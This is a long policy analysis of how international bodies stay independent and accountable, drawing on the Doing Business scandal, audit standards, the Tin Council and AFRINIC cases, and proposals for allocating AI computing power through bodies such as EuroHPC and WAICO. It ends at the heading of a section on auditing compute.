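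In 2019 Djankov, who ran the department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place on the list of most improved countries. The team checked Jordan's data and found it correct, so they raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on how to do better in the report. Machen and colleagues concluded that the change was probably a reward for Saudi Arabia's importance to the Bank. For Azerbaijan, Djankov overruled staff who had confirmed most of the country's reforms. He told the investigators that he distrusted the government's influence over the people who supplied the data. The investigators found no evidence that the president's office or the Bank's board was involved in the 2020 changes.

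The senior officials disputed much of this. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role (Devex's *The World Bank’s Doing Business scandal*). Kim said his staff might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction. Djankov said he had no role in revising the 2018 edition and did not remember the email approving it. The investigators found no proof that Kim ordered any improper change, and much of their case about him rests on what his aides believed he wanted. The evidence against Djankov is stronger because it includes his emails and building access records. The Fund's board kept Georgieva in her post that October, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly.

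Staff went along with the changes partly out of fear. Many described Djankov as a bully, and he had told a team meeting that he had contacts in the ethics office and would find out who complained. Some employees were on short contracts and could have lost the right to stay in the United States. They also had few written rules to cite. Several said he broke Bank policy by introducing a new scoring method just before publication in 2019, but nobody could produce a document that forbade it.

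The Bank cancelled the report in September 2021 and promised a "new approach", according to CFO, a finance magazine. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024. The first edition had no single overall ranking, which gave governments less reason to dispute small differences in rank. The Bank also publishes the manual, the detailed data and tools for recalculating the scores. This makes it easier to catch scores that don't match the data, but offers less protection if someone changes a figure before publication.

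### Rules for data, changes and dissent

Outsiders can check a result most easily if the body publishes the raw data, but an inspection agency often can't. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency needs a Board decision and the consent of the states concerned to publish even summarised information about nuclear material, so the inspected state has a veto.

A body with secret data could instead publish a hash of it, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, before any manager or council member sees the results. Changing one number in the file produces a different code, but the code doesn't reveal what the file contains. In a dispute, independent reviewers with security clearance could use the hash to confirm that they had the original data. This would expose later tampering, though it can't prove that the first measurement was made honestly.

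A change log should record who altered a figure, when, why and who asked for it. Recording the reason isn't enough, because each of China's three changes had an explanation that an expert could defend. The bias came from looking only for changes that would help China. A rule could require staff who correct one country's figure to check the same item for every comparable country. Keeping the rankings from everyone outside the team until the data are final, as Machen and colleagues recommended, would also help, because managers can't easily adjust a result they haven't seen.

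Staff who disagree with a change should be able to attach a short dissent to the version that the council receives, without their manager's permission. They also need somewhere to complain outside the chain of command, and contracts that don't depend on the person they are complaining about. But governments will quote dissents selectively. In 1991 Iraq's governor dismissed one inspection team's findings as a "difference of opinion among inspectors". The body could limit this by publishing a reply beside each dissent and keeping staff names confidential.

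Auditing bodies should fix publication dates well in advance. In October 2017 one of Kim's aides told the *Doing Business* team not to release the report while China's rank was "still under discussion", and the changes followed within two days. With a fixed date, the state under review could have a set period, perhaps three weeks, to point out errors. The report would include the state's comments, and the head of the body would have to explain any correction in the log. One short postponement might be reasonable if publication would endanger inspectors.

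Secrecy after that date has limited value. When the IAEA circulated its restricted report on Iran on 13 November 2026, two news agencies had seen it the same day. Publishing an official summary on a known date would give every government and the public the same account and make it harder for council members to leak only the parts that suit them.

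## Holding the body itself to account

Secure funding and fixed terms protect a careless or corrupt organisation as well as a good one, and some of the failures at Oil-for-Food and the World Bank came from inside. An allocation body may also come to serve whoever already holds most of the resource. Somebody has to check the body without being able to dictate its decisions.

### Who can review an international body

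Arrangements differ between organisations, but these are typical:

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | What it can compel | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor, such as the UN's OIOS | The Secretary-General, with the General Assembly's approval | Access to staff and records | The Secretary-General and the General Assembly |
| External auditor, such as the UN Board of Auditors | The General Assembly | Access to the accounts and the records behind them | The General Assembly |
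| Evaluation office, such as that of the UN Development Programme | Usually the organisation's head, its council or both | A formal response from managers | The council |
| Staff tribunal, such as the ILO's | The conference of ILO member states | Cancellation of a decision about an employee, and compensation | Nobody, but it publishes its judgments |
| Complaint panel, such as the World Bank's Inspection Panel | The Bank's executive directors, from the president's nominees | Answers and files from managers, but no remedy | The executive directors |
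| National court | The state where it sits | Whatever national law allows, unless the body has immunity | Nobody in the organisation |

Auditors and evaluators can recommend changes but can't impose them, and they report to the council even when council members caused the problem. A staff tribunal can overrule member states, as José Bustani's case showed, but only in employment disputes. A fishing company that loses its quota can't appeal to a staff tribunal, and a complaint panel usually hears only people harmed by a project. States and companies that object to an allocation may therefore have nowhere to appeal except the council that made it.

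### A standard for auditors

INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, endorsed its Lima Declaration in 1977. The second article, reproduced in INTOSAI's *Independence*, says that auditors can work objectively only if they are independent of the organisation they audit and protected from outside influence. An audit office can't be absolutely independent, because it is part of the state, so the article says the constitution should establish as much independence as the office needs and a supreme court should protect it.

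In practice, according to IDI's *What is SAI independence*, a guide from INTOSAI's development arm, auditors should choose what to audit and draft their reports freely. They should also be able to ask parliament directly for money and decide how to spend it. INTOSAI's Mexico Declaration of 2007 expanded these ideas into eight principles, which PASAI's *8 Pillars of Independence*, from the association of Pacific audit offices, sets out in short form:

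- an effective legal framework
- independence for the head of the office, including security of tenure
- a broad mandate and full discretion in carrying it out
- unrestricted access to information
- the right and the duty to report
- freedom to decide what reports contain and when to publish them
- effective follow-up of recommendations
- control over the office's own money, management and administration

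These conditions are hard to meet. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* states that no national audit office meets all of its detailed provisions. The UN's internal auditors fell well short of these conditions during the Oil-for-Food Programme, and the reforms that followed gave them an advisory committee but not their own budget. The external Board of Auditors came closer to meeting the conditions but still found no fraud.

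The standard is also less effective in an international organisation. A national auditor can bypass a minister and go to parliament, but the assembly that funds an international auditor consists of the same governments that sit on the council. An auditor who wants to investigate whether those governments put pressure on staff must ask them to fund the investigation. A multi-year audit budget would reduce this problem.

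PASAI's *SAI independence checklist* advises an audit office to account fully for its own spending in return for more independence. Its work could be reviewed by another country's audit office rather than by the managers it audits.

### The Tin Council's unpaid debts

The International Tin Council was a treaty organisation of producing and consuming countries, based in London. It ran a buffer stock, buying tin when the price fell towards an agreed floor and selling when the price neared a ceiling. In the early 1980s demand was weak and producers outside the agreement were expanding, so the Council kept buying, increasingly with borrowed money. In October 1985 it ran out of cash and stopped trading. The price of tin collapsed, and the Council could not pay its banks or honour its contracts with metal brokers.

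The creditors sued the member states, asked the English courts to wind up the Council like an insolvent company, and tried to have a receiver pursue its members for the money, but all three attempts failed. After 23 days of argument, the Court of Appeal in *J.H. Rayner (Mincing Lane) Ltd. v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988) refused to wind up the Council, and two of the three judges rejected the claim that its members owed the debts.

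The House of Lords gave the final ruling on 26 October 1989, in *J.H. Rayner (Mincing Lane) Limited v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1989). British law had given the Council the legal capacities of a company, so the Council alone was party to its contracts. The judges found no rule of international law that made members liable whenever a treaty did not address their liability. English courts also could not enforce the tin treaty itself, because Parliament had never made it part of English law. For the same reason, the courts could not appoint a receiver, whose claims against the members would have depended on the treaty. The members paid part of the claims in a 1990 settlement, though no court had forced them to.

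The Tin Council's member governments didn't have to pay its debts, just as shareholders don't have to pay a company's. But a company's creditors can use insolvency law to take control of its remaining assets and investigate its directors. The Council's creditors had no such procedure, although governments had directed the Council throughout. A founding treaty could prevent a repeat by capping what the body may borrow, stating whether members must cover its debts, and giving creditors access to arbitration.

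### AFRINIC and the courts of Mauritius

AFRINIC, one of five regional registries that hand out internet addresses, has had the opposite problem, because national courts can control almost everything it does. It is a private company registered in Mauritius, not a body created by treaty, and its members are mostly network operators. The older type of address, IPv4, is scarce and therefore valuable.

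AFRINIC's first scandal came in 2019, when an independent researcher and South African journalists reported that an employee had helped to misappropriate millions of IP addresses. The registry then audited its records, but outsiders had exposed the problem.

A dispute with one member, Cloud Innovation, followed in 2020. According to *Africa's internet gatekeeper battles litigation siege as recovery falters* (2026), AFRINIC accused the company of breaking its registration agreement by leasing out addresses. AFRINIC tried to take back the addresses and end the company's membership, but a court restored both. Cloud Innovation also sued for damages, and the registry's bank accounts were frozen for amounts of up to $50 million, as Techweez's *Afrinet Internet Registry Placed Under Receivership* (2023) reports. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* listed more than 30 entries by the end of 2021, including some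 in Seychelles.

The Supreme Court of Mauritius dissolved AFRINIC's board in 2022. The following year, at Cloud Innovation's request, the court put the registry under a receiver from the country's insolvency service. The receiver's job was to preserve the business and organise the election of a new board.

That election became another fight over who would control the registry. Opponents of the process feared that the committee vetting candidates had ties to Cloud Innovation. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025) alleges that a group linked to the company had long campaigned to sway, and sometimes buy, votes. On 18 June 2025 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses worldwide, asked the court to have the committee replaced. A new receiver went ahead with voting on 23 June but then annulled the election.

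The court allowed until 30 September for another attempt. ISPA, South Africa's association of internet providers, reports in its *AFRINIC update for stakeholders* (2025) that Cloud Innovation applied in July to have AFRINIC wound up. This meant that a single member was asking a national court to close the registry for all of Africa.

Mauritian authorities disagreed about who should supervise AFRINIC. According to BTW Media, an outlet hostile to AFRINIC, the Registrar of Companies sought an investigation, which the Supreme Court halted for breaching company law. BTW Media also reports that the rerun election led to a court motion alleging nine procedural violations.

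The dispute continued in 2026, and by March AFRINIC was accusing a member of an organised campaign to "disrupt and/or paralyse" it. BTW Media reports that Cloud Innovation appeared on the official register of members on 13 May, almost a year after the court had ordered its inclusion, and had disappeared from it by 22 May. On 14 May the court issued an interim order against Cloud Innovation. AFRINIC (2026) said a subsidiary of the company had falsely claimed that the court had authorised address leasing.

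Cloud Innovation initially had a reasonable case for some protection. A registry that can cancel the addresses a business depends on, with no outside appeal, has too much power. The original dispute was over whether one member could lease its addresses, but the court's remedies affected the whole organisation. A specialised arbitration panel might have settled the dispute in months and left the registry running.

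An agreement with the host state could protect a body's operating funds and allocation decisions from national courts, provided the body accepts binding arbitration. The Tin Council shows why that condition matters. The agreement should also bar the host government from using company law to supervise allocations. The body would still be wise to keep copies of its records in another country and name a standby operator.

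### Does accountability reduce independence?

If a body performs better when states leave it alone, holding it to account might seem to harm its performance. Ranjit Lall, a political scientist at Oxford, has tested this with two datasets. *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) compares 53 organisations, using performance ratings by five donor governments. *Making International Institutions Work* (2023) extends the data to 54 organisations and ratings from 2008 to 2018, and adds a sixth assessor, a network of donor countries.

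Lall measured formal autonomy from charters and rules. He recorded whether staff were supposed to propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the council's agenda, whether the council could decide by majority, and whether the organisation could raise money from non-state sources. He measured actual autonomy by surveying the organisations about what happened in practice and taking the shares of non-state income from their accounts. The later index also included whether members had equal votes.

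| | 2017 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Items in each index | 6 | 7 |
| Correlation between formal and actual autonomy | 0.35, not statistically significant | −0.05 |
| Link between actual autonomy and performance | Positive, and significant in five of six models | Strongly positive |
| Link between formal autonomy and performance | Not significant in any model | Weak |

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) illustrates the gap between a body's formal powers and its use of them. Its constitution lets the director-general propose policies and lets members make most decisions by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates propose the main programmes, and members almost always decide by consensus. The World Food Programme has similar formal powers but uses more of them. During the Cold War, its staff secured food projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite informal opposition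 from the United States, its largest donor. Donors rate the World Food Programme far above the FAO.

Formal rules may still be valuable despite these results, because Lall's index does not measure secure tenure, recusal or an inspector's right of access, the protections most important to an audit body. The correlation also varied considerably between the studies, so its exact size deserves little weight. Successful organisations may also earn more freedom, which would produce the same pattern even if freedom did not improve performance. Lall tried to rule this out statistically in 2017 but acknowledged that he could not verify a key assumption.

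Lall distinguishes the control that states exercise through the council from newer accountability mechanisms that also let outsiders question a body. He scored five of these from 0 to 5: access to information, evaluation, complaint panels, investigation of staff misconduct, and participation by outside groups. Organisations with higher totals performed better, even after he controlled for actual autonomy. An organisation can therefore answer to more people without giving governments more control over its decisions.

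The benefit of these mechanisms looks modest. Predicted performance, on an index where 0 is average, rises from −0.43 for an organisation with none of them to 0.46 for one with the highest total in the sample. A one-standard-deviation difference in actual autonomy is associated with a performance difference of about 0.66. Individually, only complaint panels and access to information had a statistically significant link with performance in the main analysis. Evaluation offices and investigation units had almost no link, though they may still prevent fraud that donors' ratings would miss.

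A second analysis suggested that the mechanisms improve performance, rather than the reverse. It relies partly on the assumption that partnerships with outside groups affect performance only by increasing autonomy or accountability. Lall's own 2017 article gives a reason to doubt that assumption, since partners may improve results directly by doing work that an organisation can't do itself.

### Why organisations accept outside scrutiny

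Organisations rarely adopt these mechanisms unprompted. Lall found stronger mechanisms in organisations that worked closely with many outside partners, especially campaign groups and charities, and in those whose work was hard for outsiders to monitor. Bodies that allocate money or other resources scored about two points higher on the 25-point total.

The World Bank's Inspection Panel grew out of a scandal over a dam project the Bank was funding on India's Narmada River. In the 1980s local groups found that the project had broken the Bank's own social and environmental rules. An independent review in 1992 was damning, and a leaked internal report showed that the Bank's projects in general were getting worse. Some 250 organisations from 37 countries then threatened to campaign for cuts in donors' contributions. The US Congress used the threat of cuts to make the Bank accept a complaint panel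 and an access-to-information policy.

A threat to withhold money can damage an inspection agency, but here it produced a lasting check on the Bank that did not depend on one government's wishes. This was because Congress demanded a procedure that others could use, rather than a particular decision on a loan.

Donor pressure alone was less effective at two UN agencies, UNCTAD (trade) and UNIDO (industry). Around the same time, some large donors told both to become more accountable and effective or face abolition. Few outside groups joined in, and the agencies largely ignored the ultimatum. A technical body that works only with governments may therefore need these mechanisms in its founding treaty, because it may never face a public campaign for them.

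### Applying the findings to inspectors

Lall's sample consists mostly of large development and humanitarian organisations and includes neither the IAEA nor the OPCW. Only about a quarter of the organisations monitor compliance, and these tend to have little autonomy in practice. Governments may exert more control over a body that monitors them than over one that delivers food, so a monitoring body's staff might find it harder to gain autonomy through partnerships with charities.

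The performance ratings also come from donors, who may rate an organisation highly for reasons that the governments it inspects would not share. The assessors consulted other groups and broadly agreed with one another, which makes favouritism by any one donor less likely. But an organisation can have a good overall rating and still fail seriously. The World Bank had the highest average rating in the sample and some of the strongest accountability mechanisms, yet its managers altered the *Doing Business* data during the period the ratings cover.

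Access to information is the hardest of these mechanisms to use in a body that handles military or commercial secrets. Lall describes a study he conducted with Dan Honig and Bradley Parks, which covered more than 20,000 projects at 12 development agencies. Access policies were associated with better results only where people could appeal a refusal to an independent panel. An inspection agency could give such a panel security clearance and let it order the release of anything managers had classified merely to avoid embarrassment.

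## Allocating computing power

EuroHPC, the European Union's joint undertaking for supercomputers, has allocated compute since 2021. Compute is processing capacity for tasks such as training and running AI systems. Countries get national shares of EuroHPC's compute according to what they pay, and researchers, companies and public bodies compete for a common share.

### How EuroHPC divides a supercomputer

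EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* reproduces the main articles of the 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC. EuroHPC owns the most powerful supercomputers outright and co-owns mid-range ones with the countries that host them. The Union pays up to half the cost of a top machine and up to 35 percent of a mid-range one, and gets a proportional share of the computing time. The host country gets the rest. Countries that jointly host a machine agree among themselves how to divide their time.

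Countries buy their national shares before a machine starts running, so they don't need to win them in a vote. This avoids the kind of fight that ICCAT has over tuna. But a country that can't afford to help host a machine gets no national share, so its researchers depend on the common share. The 2021 rules also limited how many machines a rich country could collect by making a host wait at least five years before bidding for a newer one.

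The governing board has one representative from each participating country and one from the European Commission, which acts for the Union. Under the statutes, published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission holds half the votes and can't split them. The countries share the other half in a way that depends on the decision:

| Decision | How the countries' half works | What a decision needs |
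|---|---|---|
| Rules for access to the Union's time | Every country has an equal vote | The Commission and at least half the countries |
| Who hosts a machine | Only EU member states vote | The Commission and 55 percent of member states, with 65 percent of their population |
| Who supplies a machine, or who takes it over later | Countries vote according to what they have contributed to that machine | 75 percent of all votes |

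The Commission can therefore block any of these decisions but can't make one alone. A large contributor may also be able to block a purchase. If three countries provide 60, 30 and 10 percent of the national contributions to a machine, they have 30, 15 and 5 percent of all votes on the machine's supplier. The Commission needs the largest contributor's support, because the other two would bring its total to only 70 percent.

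Applicants for the common share answer open calls. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* lists calls for extremely large projects, regular research, AI and data-intensive work, software development and performance tests. Access is free for open research, and users must report on their results. PRACE, an older European computing partnership, ran the peer review until EuroHPC took it over at the end of 2022.

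Governments still make the final decision on the results. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists the board's approval of the projects selected for regular access in July 2026 and for extreme-scale access in November. The regulation makes fair and transparent peer review only a "guiding principle".

EuroHPC's board must publish rules for identifying and avoiding conflicts of interest. The statutes' articles on voting don't exclude a country from a decision about its own machine, and they give the most votes on purchases to the countries with the most money at stake. Weighting votes this way makes sense for purchases, because the biggest contributors lose most from a bad choice. It would be a poor way to choose between applicants, and EuroHPC doesn't use it for that.

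EuroHPC also has some of the outside checks that many allocation bodies lack. Each host must submit an audit report every January with data on who used the machine. Applicants can complain to the European Ombudsman about a decision. The board monitors how much of the Union's computing time goes to each country and can adjust how much each type of user gets.

### Access without a competition

Projects that the EU considers strategic can skip the open calls. The main example is Destination Earth, an EU initiative to build a detailed digital replica of the planet. In October 2024 its organisers asked for time on five supercomputers for the next two years. EuroHPC's executive director assessed whether the request was relevant, and the Commission agreed that the project was strategic. The director then assessed the request on technical grounds, and the board endorsed the result, according to EuroHPC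 JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024).

The Commission was judging a project of the Union, which it represents on the board. Its opinion was probably a formality, because the 2021 regulation had already named Destination Earth as strategic. But nobody had to consider competing projects, so nobody had to show that Destination Earth was the best use of the computing time.

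The quota for strategic projects limits how much harm a biased choice can do. Destination Earth receives half of it, or 5 percent of EuroHPC's time on each machine. Where EuroHPC controls half of a machine, that is 2.5 percent of the machine's total time. The board can reduce the award if the project doesn't use its time. But Destination Earth may also use the other half of the quota until another strategic project gets access. In October 2026, the board renewed Destination Earth's access for 2027 and 2028.

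The executive director must grant direct access, without a board vote on the individual request, when the Union asks for it for a health, climate or other emergency, or for its security and defence. A board of about thirty governments would be too slow in an emergency. The case for skipping the vote is weaker for defence work, because much of it can be planned and secrecy makes it hard for other users to question the request.

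### AI gigafactories

In January 2026 the EU extended EuroHPC's rules to AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for developing and running the biggest AI models. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, the EU pays up to 17 percent of the investment in a centre's computing equipment, and one or more countries must contribute at least as much. A consortium, which may consist of private companies, pays the rest and the running costs.

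Public bodies again get computing time in proportion to the money they contribute. If the Union and a country each pay 17 percent, together they control 34 percent of the time, and the consortium controls 66 percent. Peer review or any other public rule for choosing users would therefore apply to only about a third of the centre's computing time. A body that relies more on private money has less compute to allocate.

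The rules give governments some control over the rest. Each gigafactory must have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the countries that helped pay for it. The consortium needs this body's approval before signing a sensitive access agreement with a foreign organisation, changing the centre's ownership or significantly changing its purpose. Votes on decisions about this body are weighted by each country's contribution, and a decision needs 75 percent of the vote.

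Some consortia may include the companies that supply the chips. A supplier might then choose its own products, or learn about rivals' work from how they use the machines. The regulation requires "enhanced conflict-of-interest safeguards" in such cases but leaves the details to each centre's contract.

The regulation also creates a small shared pool of computing time. Countries may donate some of their own computing time to the Union, which must use it mainly for start-ups and small companies. The Union may also give free computing time to projects that develop advanced open AI models, chosen through an EU-wide competition. Donations don't count towards a country's contributions, so a country can't gain extra votes by donating.

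The fund's weakness is that donations are voluntary. A global fund could instead require each member to provide a fixed share of its new capacity, perhaps 2 percent. Governments would probably accept that more easily than pooling all their compute, but rich countries would keep the other 98 percent, much as they kept their own vaccine orders outside COVAX.

### When one government decides

In June 2026 the United States decided on its own who could use two AI models from Anthropic, an American company. The government allocated access to the models rather than to the chips behind them, but it did so in a similar way, using a list of approved users.

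On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

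Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he attached a list of them to his letter. The same day OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had approved. The Commerce Department ended the order against Anthropic on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

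The government had a serious concern, because Amazon and other companies had warned that people could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published its order, so outsiders could not settle the question.

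The legal basis was also uncertain. For years, the department had not treated remote use of software as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

In July CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest AI models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approved private companies' releases.

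A single government can act quickly, and it may have intelligence that it would not share with a council. An international body that needed consensus might not have reached agreement before the danger had passed. But foreign governments whose companies lost access had no vote, no published criteria to cite and nowhere to appeal except perhaps an American court. Semafor reported that European officials expressed frustration at their new dependence on Washington. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official, proposes a small UN unit to evaluate new models. The unit would give other countries their own information but no say over access.

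### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has sponsored an international alternative. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more soon joined. Its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States or any EU country.

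A council of member states makes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out. One of WAICO's tasks is to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it. This matching does not yet amount to allocating compute, but the council could develop it to do so.

According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the agreement's council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 37 members, 25 must attend and 17 votes could be enough. The agreement takes effect after only three countries have ratified it. If no others had ratified it by then, two of the three could hold a valid meeting and make every decision.

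This voting rule prevents the kind of blockade that closed the WTO's Appellate Body. The agreement offers less protection to experts and staff, since the council and the secretariat are WAICO's only two permanent organs. The council can set up expert groups but can presumably also close them. A panel that recommended allocations would be safer if the founding agreement had created it.

Money could give some members more influence than their votes do. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the council approves and the gift doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. A chip maker or a rich state could therefore offer compute for the projects it prefers, and a council with little compute of its own would find the offer hard to refuse.

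SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* points out that most members have limited technical abilities. China hosts the headquarters and is likely to be the main supplier of compute. It has one of 37 votes, but in a matching scheme the supplier decides what to offer. Other members could reduce this advantage by asking suppliers to commit a set amount of compute in advance and letting an expert panel choose the users.

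### Votes by use and access for compliance

A body that needs the United States to join may have to offer it more than an equal vote. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, looks for a compromise in the history of Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work.

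Intelsat gave members votes according to their expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent under the first agreement. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. The other members initially held 39.9 percent, so they could block an American proposal on these matters if members with more than 27.4 percent of all votes opposed it or abstained. After 60 days without agreement, some decisions on matters such as budgets and launches needed only 8.5 percent besides the American votes.

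Most decisions were in fact unanimous. The first agreement also required the members to negotiate a new one, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent. This is a useful precedent for starting quickly with a dominant member and reducing its power later, but it depended on American goodwill. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to take part. It might not feel the same need for partners in AI.

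Votes based on use would be risky in a body that allocates compute. A state that received more compute would use more, gain votes and have more say over the next allocation, as large exporters did under the coffee agreement. States could also dispute how use was measured. Intelsat estimated use from international telephone traffic but also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American share because it included calls between the mainland and Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

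Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* adapts the model to a joint AI project. Votes would depend on how much of the project each member owned, and the United States would have 52 percent. That would be enough for most decisions, but major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Members would ban the largest AI training runs outside the project.

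Countries outside the project would get a stake in it and other benefits as long as they remained in good standing. The project's members would cut off all AI-related trade with those that did not. This would give countries a continuing reason to follow the rules, which is a stronger incentive than a one-off gift. Similarly, under the original plan for the IAEA, states that received nuclear material from the Agency would accept its inspections.

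This arrangement makes every finding about compliance more consequential. If a country's good standing were decided like any ordinary matter, the United States could settle it alone and might punish a country over an unrelated dispute. A country that feared losing access would also have more reason to hide violations and put pressure on inspectors. It would be safer for a separate audit body to establish the facts, and for the treaty to list in advance how much access a country would lose for each violation and for how long.

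### A worked example

Suppose the four states from the voting-power example want to share 1,000 units of compute. A, B, C and D again have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 7 of the 10. Bargaining might give each state a share equal to its voting power, which is 14/24 for A.

Alternatively, the treaty could contain a formula. It might divide 400 units equally and the other 600 in proportion to the needs of projects that independent reviewers have approved. If those projects need 2,400 units in total, each state receives 100 units plus a quarter of what its projects need.

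| State | Votes | Units its approved projects need | Share by voting power | Share by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1,000 | 583 | 350 |
| B | 3 | 600 | 250 | 250 |
| C | 2 | 500 | 83 | 225 |
| D | 1 | 300 | 83 | 175 |

The formula more than doubles the shares of the two smallest states. B gets 250 units with or without it, so B has little reason to push for the change. A would lose 233 units, and it can block the formula because the others have only 6 votes. The others have a better chance of getting the formula into the founding treaty, when A doesn't yet have a veto and still wants them to join.

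The council might insist on voting on each award, even with a formula. When A asks for its 350 units, it has 4 votes and needs 3 more, which can come from B alone or from C and D together, so B can't block the award by itself.

An obvious safeguard against A favouring itself is recusal, which would exclude A from the vote on its own request. The council must then lower its threshold, because only 6 votes remain. If it sets the threshold at 4, B gains a veto, since C and D have only 3 votes between them. No majority rule can avoid this while B has half the remaining votes. If B is A's main rival, it could use the veto to cut off A's supply of computing power.

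The council can solve this by making approval the default. The secretariat calculates A's award from the formula, and the award stands unless enough members vote to reject it. The Seabed Authority has a similar voting threshold for rejecting mining plans that its experts support.

| Rule for A's award | Does A vote? | Who can stop the award |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 votes must approve it | Yes | B with either C or D |
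| 4 of 6 votes must approve it | No | B alone, or C and D together |
| It stands unless 4 of 6 votes reject it | No | B with either C or D |
| It stands unless 5 of 6 votes reject it | No | B and C together |
| It stands unless 7 of 10 votes reject it | Yes | Nobody without A's help |

Recusal and a default award work best together. With recusal alone, B can block A's award by itself. With a default award alone, A can protect any award it receives, however unfair, because the others can't reach 7 votes. With both, A can't save its own award, and B needs at least one ally to reject it.

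The better threshold depends on how much members trust the secretariat. Requiring 5 votes better protects A from a hostile B, but it also protects awards that the secretariat got wrong. A lower threshold makes more sense if governments can easily influence the secretariat or the reviewers.

Members can still trade favours. When B's request comes up, A has 4 of the remaining 7 votes, so the two could agree not to oppose each other. A default award makes this less attractive, because a state with a good application needs fewer favours. The exclusion should also cover the council's discussion and private talks with the secretariat, since members of the IMF's board seem to have most of their influence before a vote.

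### Why compute is unlike fish or coffee

Unused computing time is lost, whereas coffee can be stored for a better year and an uncaught tuna stays in the sea and may breed. Chips also lose value as better ones appear. The 2021 rules allowed EuroHPC to hand a top supercomputer over to its host, sell it or scrap it after five years. A six-month dispute about who may use such a machine would waste a tenth of that period.

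Delay is therefore an effective way to block a rival, which is another reason for a default award. A body should also let others use the disputed computing time until the dispute is resolved, just as Destination Earth may use the unclaimed part of the strategic quota. It could then compensate the winner of the dispute with later time, though an hour next year may be worth less to a company racing its competitors.

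People can also use computing power remotely from another continent, so it is hard to tell from a chip's location who benefits from it. The US government responded to this in November 2026 with a rule against using data centres in third countries to get around its chip controls (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

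Under the rule, sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world requires a US licence if the data centre will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (cited in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). A data centre may also need permission to change how it uses chips that it already has (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

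An international pool would have to work within such controls. If WAICO bought American chips to serve its members, it would need a US licence to offer Chinese companies more than that limit. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires licences, with some exceptions, for advanced chips going to several countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil. All three belong to WAICO. The United States could therefore restrict the organisation's supply even without a seat on its council.

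Remote use lets the allocation body cut off a user without seizing equipment. But the country that hosts the machines can also cut off everyone else. A pool would be safer with data centres in several countries, so that no single host could close it. The allocation body would also have to count the compute that members rent elsewhere. Otherwise a state could rent a large amount abroad and still claim to need help from the pool.

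Computing power, like enriched uranium and unlike fish, has military uses. The same chips can train a model to design medicines or to plan cyberattacks, and a user can switch from one to the other after winning computing time. A ban on military use therefore has little effect unless someone can check what the machines are doing. WAICO's agreement limits it to civilian work. EuroHPC's 2021 regulation required a focus on civilian uses, but the 2026 version of the relevant paragraph omits that wording, and the gigafactory rules allow special access for security projects.

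A default award is also riskier when the resource is dangerous, because the user can start if the council does nothing. The body could issue compute in monthly instalments and let any two members suspend an award for 30 days while experts with security clearance examined it. Rivals might abuse this power, as members of the Oil-for-Food committee could abuse their power to put contracts on hold. The body could therefore limit each member to a few suspensions a year and resume an award automatically unless the experts found a real danger.

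## Auditing computing power and AI models

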